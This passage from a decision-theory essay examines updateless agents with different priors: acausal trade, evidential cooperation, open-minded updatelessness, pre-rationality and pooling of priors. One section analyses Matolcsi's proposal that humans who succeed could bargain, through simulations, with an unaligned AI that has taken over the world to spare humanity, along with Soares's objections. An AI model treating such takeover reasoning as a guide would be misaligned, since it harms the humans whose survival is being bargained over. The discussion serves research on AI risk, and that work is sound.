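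Treutlein gives an example with two types of player. A selfish action is worth 3 to the player's own type and nothing to the other, while a cooperative action is worth 2 to both. With one other player, equally likely to be either type, mutual cooperation is worth 4 and mutual selfishness 4.5, so nobody cooperates. With ten others, mutual cooperation is worth 2 + 10 × 2 = 22 and mutual selfishness is worth 3 + 10 × 1.5 = 18.

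These payoffs amount to a trade with g = 2, because a player gives up 1 so that the other type gains 2. By the condition for A and B, the trade should fail if each type puts the odds that another player is like itself above 2 to 1. It does fail when each type thinks that 90% of other players share its goals, because selfishness is then worth 3 + 10 × 2.7 = 30, while cooperation is still worth 22.

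Such beliefs can arise even from a common prior. Suppose everyone initially thinks it equally likely that 90% of civilisations want libraries and that 90% want gardens. A civilisation that finds it wants libraries raises its probability for the first possibility to 0.9, so it thinks any other civilisation has a 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% chance of wanting libraries too. Civilisations that want gardens reason the same way about gardens, so trade is possible only if g is above 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6.

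Updateless civilisations would evaluate the trade under the prior they shared before learning what they wanted, so they would accept it for any g above 1. Treutlein deliberately uses the updated probabilities to represent players with different beliefs, and leaves open whether players ought to update on their own type. For updateless agents with different priors, neither choice removes the disagreement, because it is already in their priors.

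### Gains that shrink instead of vanishing

The threshold on g comes from assuming that each unit of resources is worth as much as the last. If returns diminish, B loses almost nothing by giving up a few gardens to build its first libraries, so some trade is nearly always worthwhile. Treutlein compares square-root returns with logarithmic returns and finds that in the square-root case, the gains fall roughly with the square of each party's belief in the other. The researcher Stuart Armstrong had called this a "double decrease", since each party both gives and receives less when the parties think each other less likely.

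The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose each party has one unit of resources, gives a share s to the other's goal, and assigns weight w to the other's world. With square-root returns, each expects (1 − w) × √(1 − s) + w × √s. The best share makes the gain over not trading equal to

√(1 + 1/R) − 1

where R is the prior odds ratio. If R is large, this is about 1/(2R). The table sets it beside a logarithmic case, in which a share r of a party's resources is worth log(1 + 99r).

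| Weight on the other's world | Prior odds ratio | Share given, square root | Gain, square root | Share given, logarithm | Gain, logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 41% | 50% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 9 | 10% | 5.4% | 24% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 81 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9% | 3.5% |

With A's and B's priors, the gain is therefore a small fraction of what it would be if each gave both worlds equal weight. It might still matter if a galaxy's resources are at stake, but any fixed amount of resources needed to model the other party could easily exceed it.

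### Which results need a common prior

Treutlein assumes that everyone knows the model and shares one prior over types, leaves separate priors to future work, and is unsure how much of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) would still hold without the assumption. Some of the results depend on it more than others.

The condition for gains from trade depends only on the probabilities each type assigns after learning what it is, so this result holds whether those probabilities came from one prior or several.

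The equilibrium theorem carries over in part. Treutlein uses Wolfgang Spohn's *dependency equilibrium*, a joint probability distribution over everyone's actions in which each player's action has the highest expected payoff given that the player takes it. Any outcome that every type likes at least as much as what it gets when everybody acts selfishly is a dependency equilibrium. The proof calculates each type's payoff from that type's own beliefs about who the others are, so those beliefs needn't come from a common prior. The proof does require everyone to agree on how the players' actions depend on one another. Treutlein calls this agreement too restrictive unless something enforces it, such as repeated play or mutual simulation. If the actions are independent, only the selfish equilibria remain.

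The theorem is also very permissive. It allows cooperation on almost any terms, so the players still need a way to choose the terms.

Oesterheld rescales everyone's utility functions to make them comparable, then has each cooperator maximise their sum. Treutlein objects that this can leave some players worse off than they would be without a compromise. Suppose that after rescaling, a unit of resources produces either 1.2 points of utility from gardens or one point from libraries. Everyone who maximises the sum then plants only gardens, so A, which values libraries and would otherwise have had them in its own world, gets nothing. Treutlein prefers the Nash solution, which many civilisations might think of independently and which guarantees that nobody does worse than at the disagreement point.

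Treutlein also shows that when everyone knows who the other players are, an outcome is Pareto-optimal only if all cooperators maximise the same weighted sum of utilities. This fails for A and B. Their priors put different weights on each world, so by the same argument that Critch and Russell used for the shared robot, A should maximise

w_A × 0.9 × u_A + w_B × 0.1 × u_B

in X, and B should maximise

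w_A × 0.1 × u_A + w_B × 0.9 × u_B

in Y. Each agent should favour its own goals in its own world, and a single compromise function for both worlds would make each give away too much by its own prior.

A and B also have no obvious disagreement point, since they never negotiate and so have no talks that could fail. Treutlein considers using the outcome in which everyone acts selfishly, but shows that with three or more players this can leave no stable compromise. Some group may do better by cooperating only among themselves, which can leave an outsider worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Agents that disagree about which other agents exist would presumably also disagree about which group to join.

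Uncertainty about whether others reason this way does not by itself make the condition for trade harder to meet. In Treutlein's extended model, only players who reason alike contribute to either side of this condition. If one civilisation in a thousand reasons this way, regardless of its goals, the gains and losses both shrink a thousandfold and the condition is unchanged. But civilisations with the same goals may be more likely to think alike. If each type of player thinks its own kind is twice as likely as the other to reason as it does, the smallest workable g doubles.

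### Whether a hostile AI would spare the Earth

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi 2024) applies acausal trade to the question of whether an AI that took over the world would kill everyone. One party is the humans in worlds where they learn to build AI that shares their goals. The other is an AI with different goals, in a world where humans failed to do this. The usual example is an AI that only wants as many paperclips as possible. The humans who succeeded could make some paperclips for the AI, and in return the AI could leave the Earth to the humans in its world.

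In Matolcsi's version, the successful humans run simulations of civilisations that are about to build powerful AI. If a simulated AI takes over and spares its humans, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. An AI that has just taken over can't tell whether it is in such a simulation, so it weighs the one planet it would lose by sparing its humans against the ten it might gain. Matolcsi considers this basically the same as acausal trade between the worlds where humans win and the worlds where they lose.

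If the AI values planets linearly, it accepts the offer when the probability of human success is above 1/11, or about 9%. If success is less likely, the humans can offer more planets. At one chance in a million, they would have to offer about a million, which would still be a tiny part of the universe they had won.

For humans who also value planets linearly, a spared planet is worth the same as one given away, so g is 1 and no common prior allows a trade. Matolcsi accepts that the trade is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, but he would give up ten planets out of a vast number to keep his friends and their children from dying. For people like him, g is enormous, so the trade is limited by how much the winners can give, which is the same limit that stopped A and B after the ten tosses.

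Several commenters doubted that humans would keep Matolcsi's promise once they were safe, and one compared it to a child's vow to spend all his money as an adult on comic books. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well honour such a vow if it cost one hundred-millionth of his wealth. Another commenter pointed out that an AI could put the chance of humans keeping the promise at one half and still accept. The ten planets would then be worth five in expectation, and the AI would need to put the probability of human success above 1/6.

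The AI also has to commit to sparing people before it becomes intelligent enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. Once it can find out, it may become certain that it isn't, and an updating AI would then see no reason to keep sparing them. An AI that was updateless from the start wouldn't need simulations, and Matolcsi agrees that running many of them adds nothing for such an AI. He keeps them in the plan for AIs that reason less thoroughly.

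### Soares's case against it

Nate Soares of MIRI had already argued that decision theory wouldn't save people from a hostile AI. In Matolcsi's summary, Soares argues that an AI won't give up half the universe for less than half a universe in return, that it may well ignore threats, and that we have no particular reason to think whoever runs simulations rewards kindness to humans. Matolcsi answers that he asks for one planet and offers ten, that he makes no threats, and that successful descendants of humans are among the people most likely to simulate this moment in history.

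Their main disagreement was about the probability that humans succeed. Soares measures it by the total weight of the branches in which they do. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, events that depend on microscopic chance go differently in different branches of reality, and each branch has a weight. Someone can give humanity a 20% chance without thinking that 20% of the branches starting from today will succeed, because they may be unsure whether the task is within humanity's reach at all, and if it isn't, nearly every branch fails. If success would take 75 lucky coincidences, each with even odds, the successful branches have a total weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, or about one in 4 × 10²². Soares notes that the inhabitants of those branches would then struggle to buy a single star for the failed ones, even with all the matter they control.

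Matolcsi doesn't see why the count should start from today instead of two hundred years ago. He thinks the relevant probability is that a civilisation roughly like ours succeeds. It only has to be similar enough that his making the proposal is evidence that somebody there would make it too.

Soares uses a weight that takes into account everything that has already made failure likely, while Matolcsi uses one that leaves most of this out, which is roughly the difference between a posterior and a prior. An AI that had taken over and seen how badly prepared people were would give success a very low probability if it updated on what it saw. An updateless AI would use the probability it gave to success before it knew any of this. Soares's figure therefore applies most directly to an updating AI, or to an updateless one whose prior already made success very unlikely.

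Soares also argued that going further back doesn't reduce what survivors must give up in the trade. There are more survivors, but they have more doomed civilisations to rescue and less reason to care about ours. Matolcsi replied that only the ratio of successes to failures matters. If one civilisation in a thousand succeeds, it has to give up a little over one planet for each of about a thousand failures, which it can easily spare. He gave a similar answer to the objection that survivors wouldn't know whether the AI wanted paperclips or gold obelisks. They could divide the planets among different goals in proportion to how often failed civilisations produce AIs with those goals, and each AI would then get its share.

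Another reader also questioned the figure of 2⁻⁷⁵. The reader suggested that if Soares's own work lowers the risk of takeover by one part in ten billion, then a single chance event around his conception could have changed the risk by that much. Even an extra week of work in the last ten years, gained by avoiding an illness, would change it by about one part in ten trillion. Both numbers are far larger than 2⁻⁷⁵. Soares replied that he had meant 2⁻⁷⁵ as the point at which a star becomes unaffordable, and that he didn't know how many chance events it would take to save a doomed Earth today. He agreed that a change fifty years ago could easily be enough.

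This helps Matolcsi less than it seems to, because the AI may lose more than a planet if sparing people delays its expansion into space. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose it at most one hundred-millionth of the resources it could reach. Even if the successful humans gave everything they had, they couldn't make up for a loss that large unless the odds of success were better than one in a hundred million. At one in ten billion, they could still trade for a planet but not for a year's delay. Matolcsi conceded that the trade would be difficult at odds of about one in a billion. Other parties, such as AIs elsewhere that want something different from the same AI, might also offer it more than the humans could.

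The two later discussed a bet on the question, and Soares withdrew one of his arguments while they were working out the terms. He had claimed that survivors would waste nearly all their payments on civilisations that had never existed, since they couldn't tell which ones had. He came to accept that they could tell, for example by waiting until a real civilisation in their own region was about to launch a hostile AI. He still thinks the plan reduces to the AI selling its creators to nearby aliens, whose plans for them might be strange, but he no longer thinks that the share of aliens who would buy them as an act of reciprocity is negligible.

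The AI would use its own estimate of the odds, not either side's. If offered Matolcsi's ten planets, an updateless AI whose prior gave successful civilisations one chance in five would spare the Earth, while one whose prior gave them one chance in a million would not, even if the two AIs agreed about everything that had happened on Earth.

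## Ways of bringing different priors together

An updateless agent that could rewrite its own prior would see no reason to, even to reach agreement with another agent. Suppose A, which gives X probability 0.9, and B, which gives it 0.1, both moved to 0.5. A would then pay the predictor who asks for $100 once X is certain and would have given $500 under Y, although by A's present prior paying loses $40 on average. B would start refusing when the prize is only $50, although by B's present prior that offer is worth $35 on average.

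### Why an updateless agent keeps its prior

Demski and colleagues prove a general version of this for UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. They assume the world is fair, meaning that how well a policy does depends only on the behaviour it produces. A world where agents were penalised just for running on one kind of chip instead of another would be unfair.

The proof compares any policy under which the agent modifies itself with one under which it only pretends to. For example, a robot could wave a soldering iron over its circuits without changing them, then act exactly as the modified robot would have. The two policies look the same from outside, so in a fair world they are worth the same. Self-modification can therefore match the agent's best option but never beat it.

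The result for UDT 1.0, which chooses one action at a time, needs stronger assumptions. One version assumes there are no traps like the red and green buttons. Another lets the agent reason about later choices it doesn't yet know, but each modification can change only one entry in the policy. The agent must also value its best future choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They call their proofs sketches. A and B choose whole policies, so the simpler theorem covers them.

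The argument that updateless agents with different priors will keep disagreeing applies only to agents that already have a prior and trust it. Someone who wants two such agents to agree can try to reach them before they settle on a prior, or give them a reason to distrust the one they have. If neither works, each agent can offer the other something in return for acting differently.

### Committing after shared evidence

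A and B could wait before becoming updateless. The updateless rule needs a fixed set of probabilities, but an agent doesn't have to fix them on its first day. If A and B update on ten tosses that include eight heads and then stop updating, they start from 0.99997 and 0.998 instead of 0.9 and 0.1.

Their odds still differ by a factor of 81, but both now give Y very little probability. The table shows how this affects their disagreement about a later predictor, who asks for $100 once X is certain and would have paid a prize if Y had been true after the same tosses.

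| Lead of heads when they commit | A's probability for Y | B's probability for Y | Prizes for which only B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | $11 to $900 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.69 | $44 to $3,600 |
| 3 | 0.0017 | 0.12 | $711 to $57,600 |
| 6 | 0.000027 | 0.0022 | $45,500 to $3.7 million |

After a lead of six, both agents refuse the $500 prize and would disagree only about prizes above $45,500. Waiting longer raises that threshold. For decisions with ordinary stakes, this is nearly as good as having the same prior.

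An agent that is already updateless has no reason to accept the proposal, and an updating agent that foresees the predictor has a reason to refuse it. On the first day, B expects to gain $440 from a policy of paying for the $500 prize. If B waits until heads lead by six, it will refuse to pay, and it will lose that gain if the predictor judges B by what it would do after such a run. Waiting also leaves an agent vulnerable to anyone who commits sooner, as in any commitment race.

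*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes an ongoing version of the same idea, which Demski calls *eventual learning*. At each moment the agent ranks policies by the beliefs it held at some earlier moment, and that earlier moment moves forward without limit. For example, an agent might always use its beliefs from a year ago. B would then pay the weekly predictor $5,200 in the first year and stop after that, because its ranking would take account of X.

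The obvious objection is that an agent that can foresee this will want to modify itself so that it never forgets the old considerations. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that fully updateless agents avoid modifying themselves either, and that an agent with a broad, ignorant prior probably would want to. The 2025 theorem proves that they avoid it in fair worlds. Demski's point about ignorant priors still stands, because the theorem measures every policy by the agent's own prior and so can't show that the prior deserves trust. Demski doesn't claim that rational agents must learn in this way. He argues that a classic updateless agent may never learn at all, even though applications of the theory usually assume it has learned what problem it faces.

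### Where a prior comes from

Waiting does not change the ratio of 81, but an argument from economics is aimed at the ratio itself. Hanson (2006) observes in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* that something must have caused each agent's prior, and that agents have beliefs about those causes. Hanson's later essay *Rationality Requires Common Priors* gives the intuition with an example. If you learned that someone had put a probe into your brain a few minutes ago and randomly changed your prior, you would probably want to change it back.

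Standard models can't express this thought, because they treat everyone's prior as common knowledge from the start. Hanson therefore embeds the standard model in a larger one, where each possible state also specifies who received which prior. Each agent has a *pre-prior* over these larger states, which describes what it would have believed before learning anyone's prior, including its own. Hanson's *pre-rationality* condition links the two. For any event E and agent i,

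q_i(E given p_1, p_2, …, p_n) = p_i(E)

where q_i is the agent's pre-prior and p_1 to p_n are the priors that the agents received. An agent's prior must match what its pre-prior would say after learning how nature handed out the priors.

Suppose a laboratory built A and B and tossed a fair coin to decide which got a prior of 0.9 for X and which got 0.1. If A believes the coin had nothing to do with X, its pre-prior must give X the same probability whichever way the toss went. But the pre-rationality condition requires that probability to be 0.9 if A received 0.9 and 0.1 if A received 0.1. A can't meet both requirements, so it isn't pre-rational. Hanson proves more generally that if an event would have been just as likely had two agents' priors been swapped, the priors must give that event the same probability.

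To keep its prior of 0.9, A must believe that the laboratory would have given it that prior only in circumstances where X really was more likely, and that B's prior carries no information about X beyond what A's own provides. B must believe the equivalent about its own prior and A's. In Hanson's example, two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Neither can explain the difference by ordinary genetic inheritance, because the laws of inheritance are the same for both and don't depend on the size of the universe.

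This is a strong objection to anyone who says "we just have different priors" and also accepts an ordinary account of how people get them. But A and B may still disagree after accepting it. An agent that finds it violates the condition can change either its prior or its account of where the prior came from, and the condition doesn't determine which. Suppose both keep the story of the coin and adopt their pre-priors' probabilities for X. Hanson doesn't require those to match. If A's pre-prior gives X 0.6 and B's gives it 0.4, the odds ratio falls from 81 to 2.25 and then stays there.

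It is also unclear whether the argument applies to updateless agents. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a forum post, summarizes the condition as saying that an agent should treat the details of its creation "like an update". But for an updateless A, learning about the laboratory's coin is only another observation. A's prior already determines its forecasts after that observation, and its ranking of policies doesn't change. Hanson's argument gives the engineers a reason to choose A's prior more carefully, but it gives A no such reason once A ranks policies by 0.9.

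Alternatively, A could be updateless about its prior too, and rank policies by its pre-prior. Suppose A satisfies Hanson's condition and thinks it was equally likely to receive a prior of 0.9 or 0.1 for X. Its pre-prior then gives X a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and so does B's if B thinks the same about itself. The prior A received becomes something like an observation, and whether A should act on it depends on the predictor.

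Demski and colleagues work out a case with the same structure. Omega shows you several demonstration tosses of a coin of unknown bias, then tosses it again. On one side Omega asks you for $10, and on the other it offers a $100 prize based on your willingness to pay. If Omega bases the prize on what you would do after exactly the tosses you saw, you should estimate the bias from them and pay unless the chance that Omega asks for money is above 10/11. If Omega bases it on how often you would pay across all the demonstrations you might have seen, you should always pay.

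An assigned prior can replace the demonstration. If the predictor with the $500 prize asks what A would do with a prior of 0.9, A still refuses, and B, whose prior is 0.1, still pays. If the predictor instead averages over both priors that each agent might have received, paying is worth 0.5 × $500 − 0.5 × $100 = $200 to each, so both pay. Being updateless about their origins therefore makes them agree about some offers, but not the ones they first disagreed about.

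Hanson's argument also assumes that priors are beliefs. In the later essay he concedes that anyone can trade probabilities for utilities without changing any choices, but replies that we usually mean different things by "unlikely" and "unimportant". If A's 0.9 measures how much it cares about X, the coin toss doesn't undermine it, just as people can know that their tastes are accidents of birth and still keep them.

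Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accepted personal utilities but not personal probabilities, when Savage's theory derives both separately for each person. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* quotes what Morris calls perhaps the most compelling argument against the common prior assumption. The argument is that people who shared a prior could never publicly disagree, yet apparently rational people do so all the time.

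The reply is that inferring different priors from public disagreement relies on the hidden assumptions in Aumann's theorem. Scientists who trained together might share a prior and still disagree in public, because they don't have common knowledge of which prior it is. Public disagreement is therefore weak evidence that priors differ. Economists could also still draw conclusions without a common prior. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* follows Morris in rejecting the claim that "anything can happen" without one. The fixed ratio between A's odds and B's is a small example of a regularity that remains.

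### Possibilities the prior left out

A prior can also omit a hypothesis altogether. Someone learning a board game may never have imagined a certain rule, which is different from thinking it unlikely. Conditioning can't add the missing hypothesis, since it only rescales probabilities the agent has already assigned. After *awareness growth*, when an agent starts to consider possibilities its prior left out, it needs a new prior that includes them.

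Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, ask what an updateless agent should do when it becomes aware of a possibility it had not considered. They worry that a commitment race could push early AI systems to adopt a policy before they have thought of everything relevant, such as a standard of fairness that the other side holds. A *closed-minded* agent ignores the new possibility and sticks to its plan. An *open-minded* agent works out what prior it should have had at the outset if it had thought of the possibility, and follows the best policy under that prior.

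Their example is a game of Chicken with different payoffs from the one above. Alice faces a predictor who reads her policy and then moves first. She gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she goes straight, −1 if it goes straight and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice never will, and otherwise goes straight. A crazy predictor always goes straight. If Alice gives the crazy type a prior probability of c,

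never swerving is worth −10 × c

swerving whenever the predictor goes straight is worth −1

so she should be willing to swerve if c is above 1/10.

Suppose it has never occurred to Alice that a predictor could be crazy. She plans never to swerve and expects the predictor to give way. It goes straight, and she thinks of the crazy type only then. A closed-minded Alice carries out her plan and crashes. An open-minded Alice works out what c should have been. If she treated the two types as equally likely, c would be 1/2, so never swerving would be worth −5 and she would swerve. Macé and colleagues call equal weights unrealistic and suggest she might instead think about the evolutionary processes that shape her opponents.

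The open-minded Alice is still updateless, like the earlier driver who kept going straight after a collision. If her revised prior gave the crazy type a 5% probability, she would crash, because under that prior never swerving is worth −0.5 and swerving is worth −1.

An opponent can exploit this. A normal predictor can foresee that if it goes straight, Alice will think of crazy predictors and swerve. So it goes straight and she gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0 against the same opponent. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always choose the best policy under the revised prior and also resist this kind of manipulation. They define a variant of Alice who refuses to revise her plan whenever revising would let an opponent exploit her. She never swerves, and loses an expected 5 if c is 1/2. They prefer the exploitable version, since an Alice who accepts her revised prior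 can't also want a policy that does worse under it.

An Alice who had known about crazy predictors from the start would also have chosen to swerve, and a normal predictor would have taken the same advantage of her. This answers the objection if her revised prior is sensible, but not if her opponent can influence how much weight she gives the new possibility. Alice yields if she gives crazy predictors a probability of only 10%. If she divided her probability equally among the types she had thought of, one surprising stunt would give the crazy type 50%. Agents might then race to perform stunts instead of racing to make commitments. Open-minded agents therefore need good principles for setting priors, and Macé and colleagues leave those principles open.

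They also list reasons why an open-minded agent might want to close its mind. Staying open may take too much computation, or the agent may expect to end up with beliefs it doesn't endorse now. Other agents may also find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. That last reason would violate the fairness assumption behind the theorem on self-modification, because the world would respond to how the agent thinks.

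Open-mindedness doesn't resolve A and B's original dispute, since both had already thought of X and Y. Suppose a third hypothesis, Z, now occurs to them both. One popular rule, *reverse Bayesianism*, requires an agent to keep the ratios between its old probabilities unchanged. If both give Z one half, A has 0.45 on X and 0.05 on Y, B has the reverse, and their odds ratio is still 81. Macé and colleagues cite objections by Mahtani and by Steele and Stefansson, who argue that a new possibility may itself be evidence about the old ones, so the ratios needn't stay the same. But A's and B's ratios might still not move closer together.

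Open-mindedness helps more if one agent had never thought of Y, since updating could not have led it to Y. Once the agent gives Y some probability, it can learn from the same tosses as everyone else, so an unbounded disagreement can become a finite one like A and B's.

### Learning which prior is right

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* extends open-mindedness from incomplete priors to mistaken ones. In Demski's thought experiment, the builders of an updateless AI are choosing its prior and have narrowed the human prior down to two candidates. People can't tell which candidate describes them better, but the AI will be able to. One candidate is so bad that an AI ranking policies by an even mixture of the two would cause what humans would consider a catastrophe, so the builders need the AI to find out which candidate is the bad one.

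An updateless AI can adopt the policy "find out which prior is the human one, then use it", but whether it will depends on what the candidate priors give weight to. Suppose, for example, that the AI thinks A's and B's priors are equally likely to be the human one, and that it will meet the predictor with the $500 prize. Paying is worth −$40 by A's prior and +$440 by B's.

If each candidate assigns value only to what the AI does in the case where that candidate is right, the best policy is to refuse in A's case and pay in B's. This policy is worth 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $440 = $220, and the AI learns what it should. But a hypothesis can also assign value to what the AI does in cases where the hypothesis is false, as Lizard World does. If each candidate gives full weight to both cases, paying in either one is worth 0.5 × (−$40) + 0.5 × $440 = $200. The AI then pays in both, even after it finds out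 that people have A's prior and consider the payment a waste.

Demski disputes the view that an agent with a good enough prior never needs to change it. On that view, the agent could treat its own later, wiser beliefs as a future observation and plan its response in advance. Demski argues that its present beliefs would then have to contain every form the later ones might take, although the later ones are about as large or larger. Demski and colleagues add that an agent with limited computing power begins with nearly arbitrary beliefs because it hasn't had time to think. They would like such an agent to act as if it had updated unless it has a good reason not to, but they don't yet know how to define an observation when the change is in the agent's own thinking.

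If A's 0.9 and B's 0.1 are accidents of this kind, neither agent has much reason to defend its number, and both might look for a better one. They would end up with the same prior if there is one correct prior to find and both search well. Demski thinks people are in the process of finding such a standard for themselves, though he describes the uncertainty as being about which beliefs we endorse, not just which ones we have.

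Demski also discusses a suggestion from Scott Garrabrant and a contributor called Diffractor, in which the agent divides its prior into hypotheses that bargain over its policy, for example by the Nash solution. The bargain then determines the weight on each hypothesis, so even the two sides of a fair coin might not get equal weight. Demski hopes that this would limit the influence of Lizard World, since a fair bargain might not concede much to a hypothesis that demands so much. He admits that the proposal is vague. In a single counterfactual mugging, the branch that pays gets nothing back, so it would agree only as part of some larger deal.

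Whether this would bring A and B together depends on how much bargaining power the hypotheses get. In Demski's earlier case of five offers to an agent with $500, suppose the prize is $500 each time and the two branches are X and Y. If X and Y bargain as equals, the agent maximises

(500 − 100n) × (500 + 500n)

where n is the number of times it pays. The product is largest at n = 2. It contains no probabilities, so A and B both pay twice. If each hypothesis has bargaining power in proportion to its prior probability, A never pays and B pays four times.

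So the bargain produces agreement only if it discards the priors that caused the disagreement. The agents must also divide the possibilities in the same way. If A treated X as two hypotheses with one vote each, it would pay once instead of twice.

### Averaging the priors

A and B could also combine their priors into one. *Linear pooling* averages their probabilities for X, which gives (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. *Geometric pooling* with equal weights multiplies their odds and takes the square root, which gives odds of √(9 × 1/9) = 1, or a probability of 0.5 again. If they pool by either rule and then see eight heads in ten tosses, their shared odds for X rise to 4,096 to 1.

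The order makes a difference if they wait to pool until after the tosses, when A's odds are 36,864 and B's are about 455.

| Procedure | Shared odds for X |
|---|---|
| Pool by either rule, then update | 4,096 |
| Update, then pool geometrically | 4,096 |
| Update, then pool linearly | About 900 |

Geometric pooling gives the same answer whether the agents pool before or after updating on the tosses, because updating multiplies both agents' odds by the same factor and so multiplies their geometric mean by that factor too. Linear pooling averages the probabilities of Y instead. A's probability is tiny, so the average is about half of B's 0.0022, however badly B's prior predicted the tosses. Weighting each posterior in proportion to the probability its agent had assigned to the tosses, about nine to one in A's favour, would also give 4,096. The Critch–Russell mixture shifts its weights in the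 same way.

The gap can change a decision. The earlier option, which pays $1 if X is true and costs $1,000 if Y is true, is worth accepting when the odds of X against Y are above 1,000 to 1. A committee that pools first will plan to accept it after eight heads in ten tosses, but one that pools linearly at the end will decline it after the same tosses. A committee that always pools its members' current probabilities linearly will sometimes abandon its own plans just because it has pooled again. Updateless agents don't face this problem, because they rank policies by their priors and have only the priors to pool.

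The agents still have to choose a pooling rule, and linear and geometric pooling can give very different results. If B's prior on X were one in a billion, linear pooling with A's 0.9 would give 0.45, while geometric pooling would give about one in ten thousand. Geometric pooling also assigns a hypothesis zero probability if any agent does. Under either rule, an agent can gain by exaggerating its confidence. If B honestly reports 0.1 and A claims 0.99 instead of 0.9, the shared prior rises from 0.5 to about 0.55 under linear pooling and about 0.77 under geometric pooling. In a contract that settles bets, by contrast, A could improve its share by seeming less sure than it was.

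Two agents who pool by the same rule with the same weights end up with the same prior. But an updateless A still expects to lose $40 if it uses the pooled probability of 0.5 with the predictor offering the $500 prize. The pooled prior is also a poor one to give a shared machine if A and B can bind themselves to a contract. A robot that thought red and green equally likely would cut Alice and Bob's cake in half, although both would rather bet on the cake's colour. Someone who agrees with Mongin that the gains from such bets are spurious might still prefer the even split.

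### Acting on a joint policy without sharing a prior

The theorem on self-modification doesn't rule out a bargain between A and B. A gains nothing by changing its prior unilaterally, but it may gain a great deal if B changes its behaviour in return.

Suppose there are two predictors. The first waits until X is certain and asks A and B for $100 each. Had Y been true, it would have given each $500, provided both would have paid. The second does the same with X and Y swapped.

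| What both agents do | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only the first predictor | −$40 | +$440 |
| Pay only the second predictor | +$440 | −$40 |
| Pay both | +$400 | +$400 |
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 |

If each pays only the predictor it favours, neither predictor awards a prize, and each agent expects to lose $10. If they agree to pay both predictors, each expects to gain $400 by its own prior. A still thinks paying the first predictor loses $40, but accepts this because B will then pay the second. Any such deal requires each agent to be able to predict that the other will keep it.

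An agent with a prior of 0.5 would also want both agents to pay both predictors. But A can follow the agreed policy while keeping its prior of 0.9, and in a fair world it does just as well as if it had switched to 0.5.

This changes if B can inspect A's prior but can't predict its policy. B might then refuse to cooperate unless it finds the number 0.5 in A's code. That would be unfair in the theorem's sense, since B would be responding to how A thinks, and rewriting itself would be worth up to $400 to A by its old prior. If B did the same, they really would have a common prior, but they would also use it in every later decision. Each time the predictor made A alone the ordinary $500 offer, the new A would pay, which the old A would count as a $40 loss. The old A would therefore agree to the change only if it expected fewer than ten such offers.
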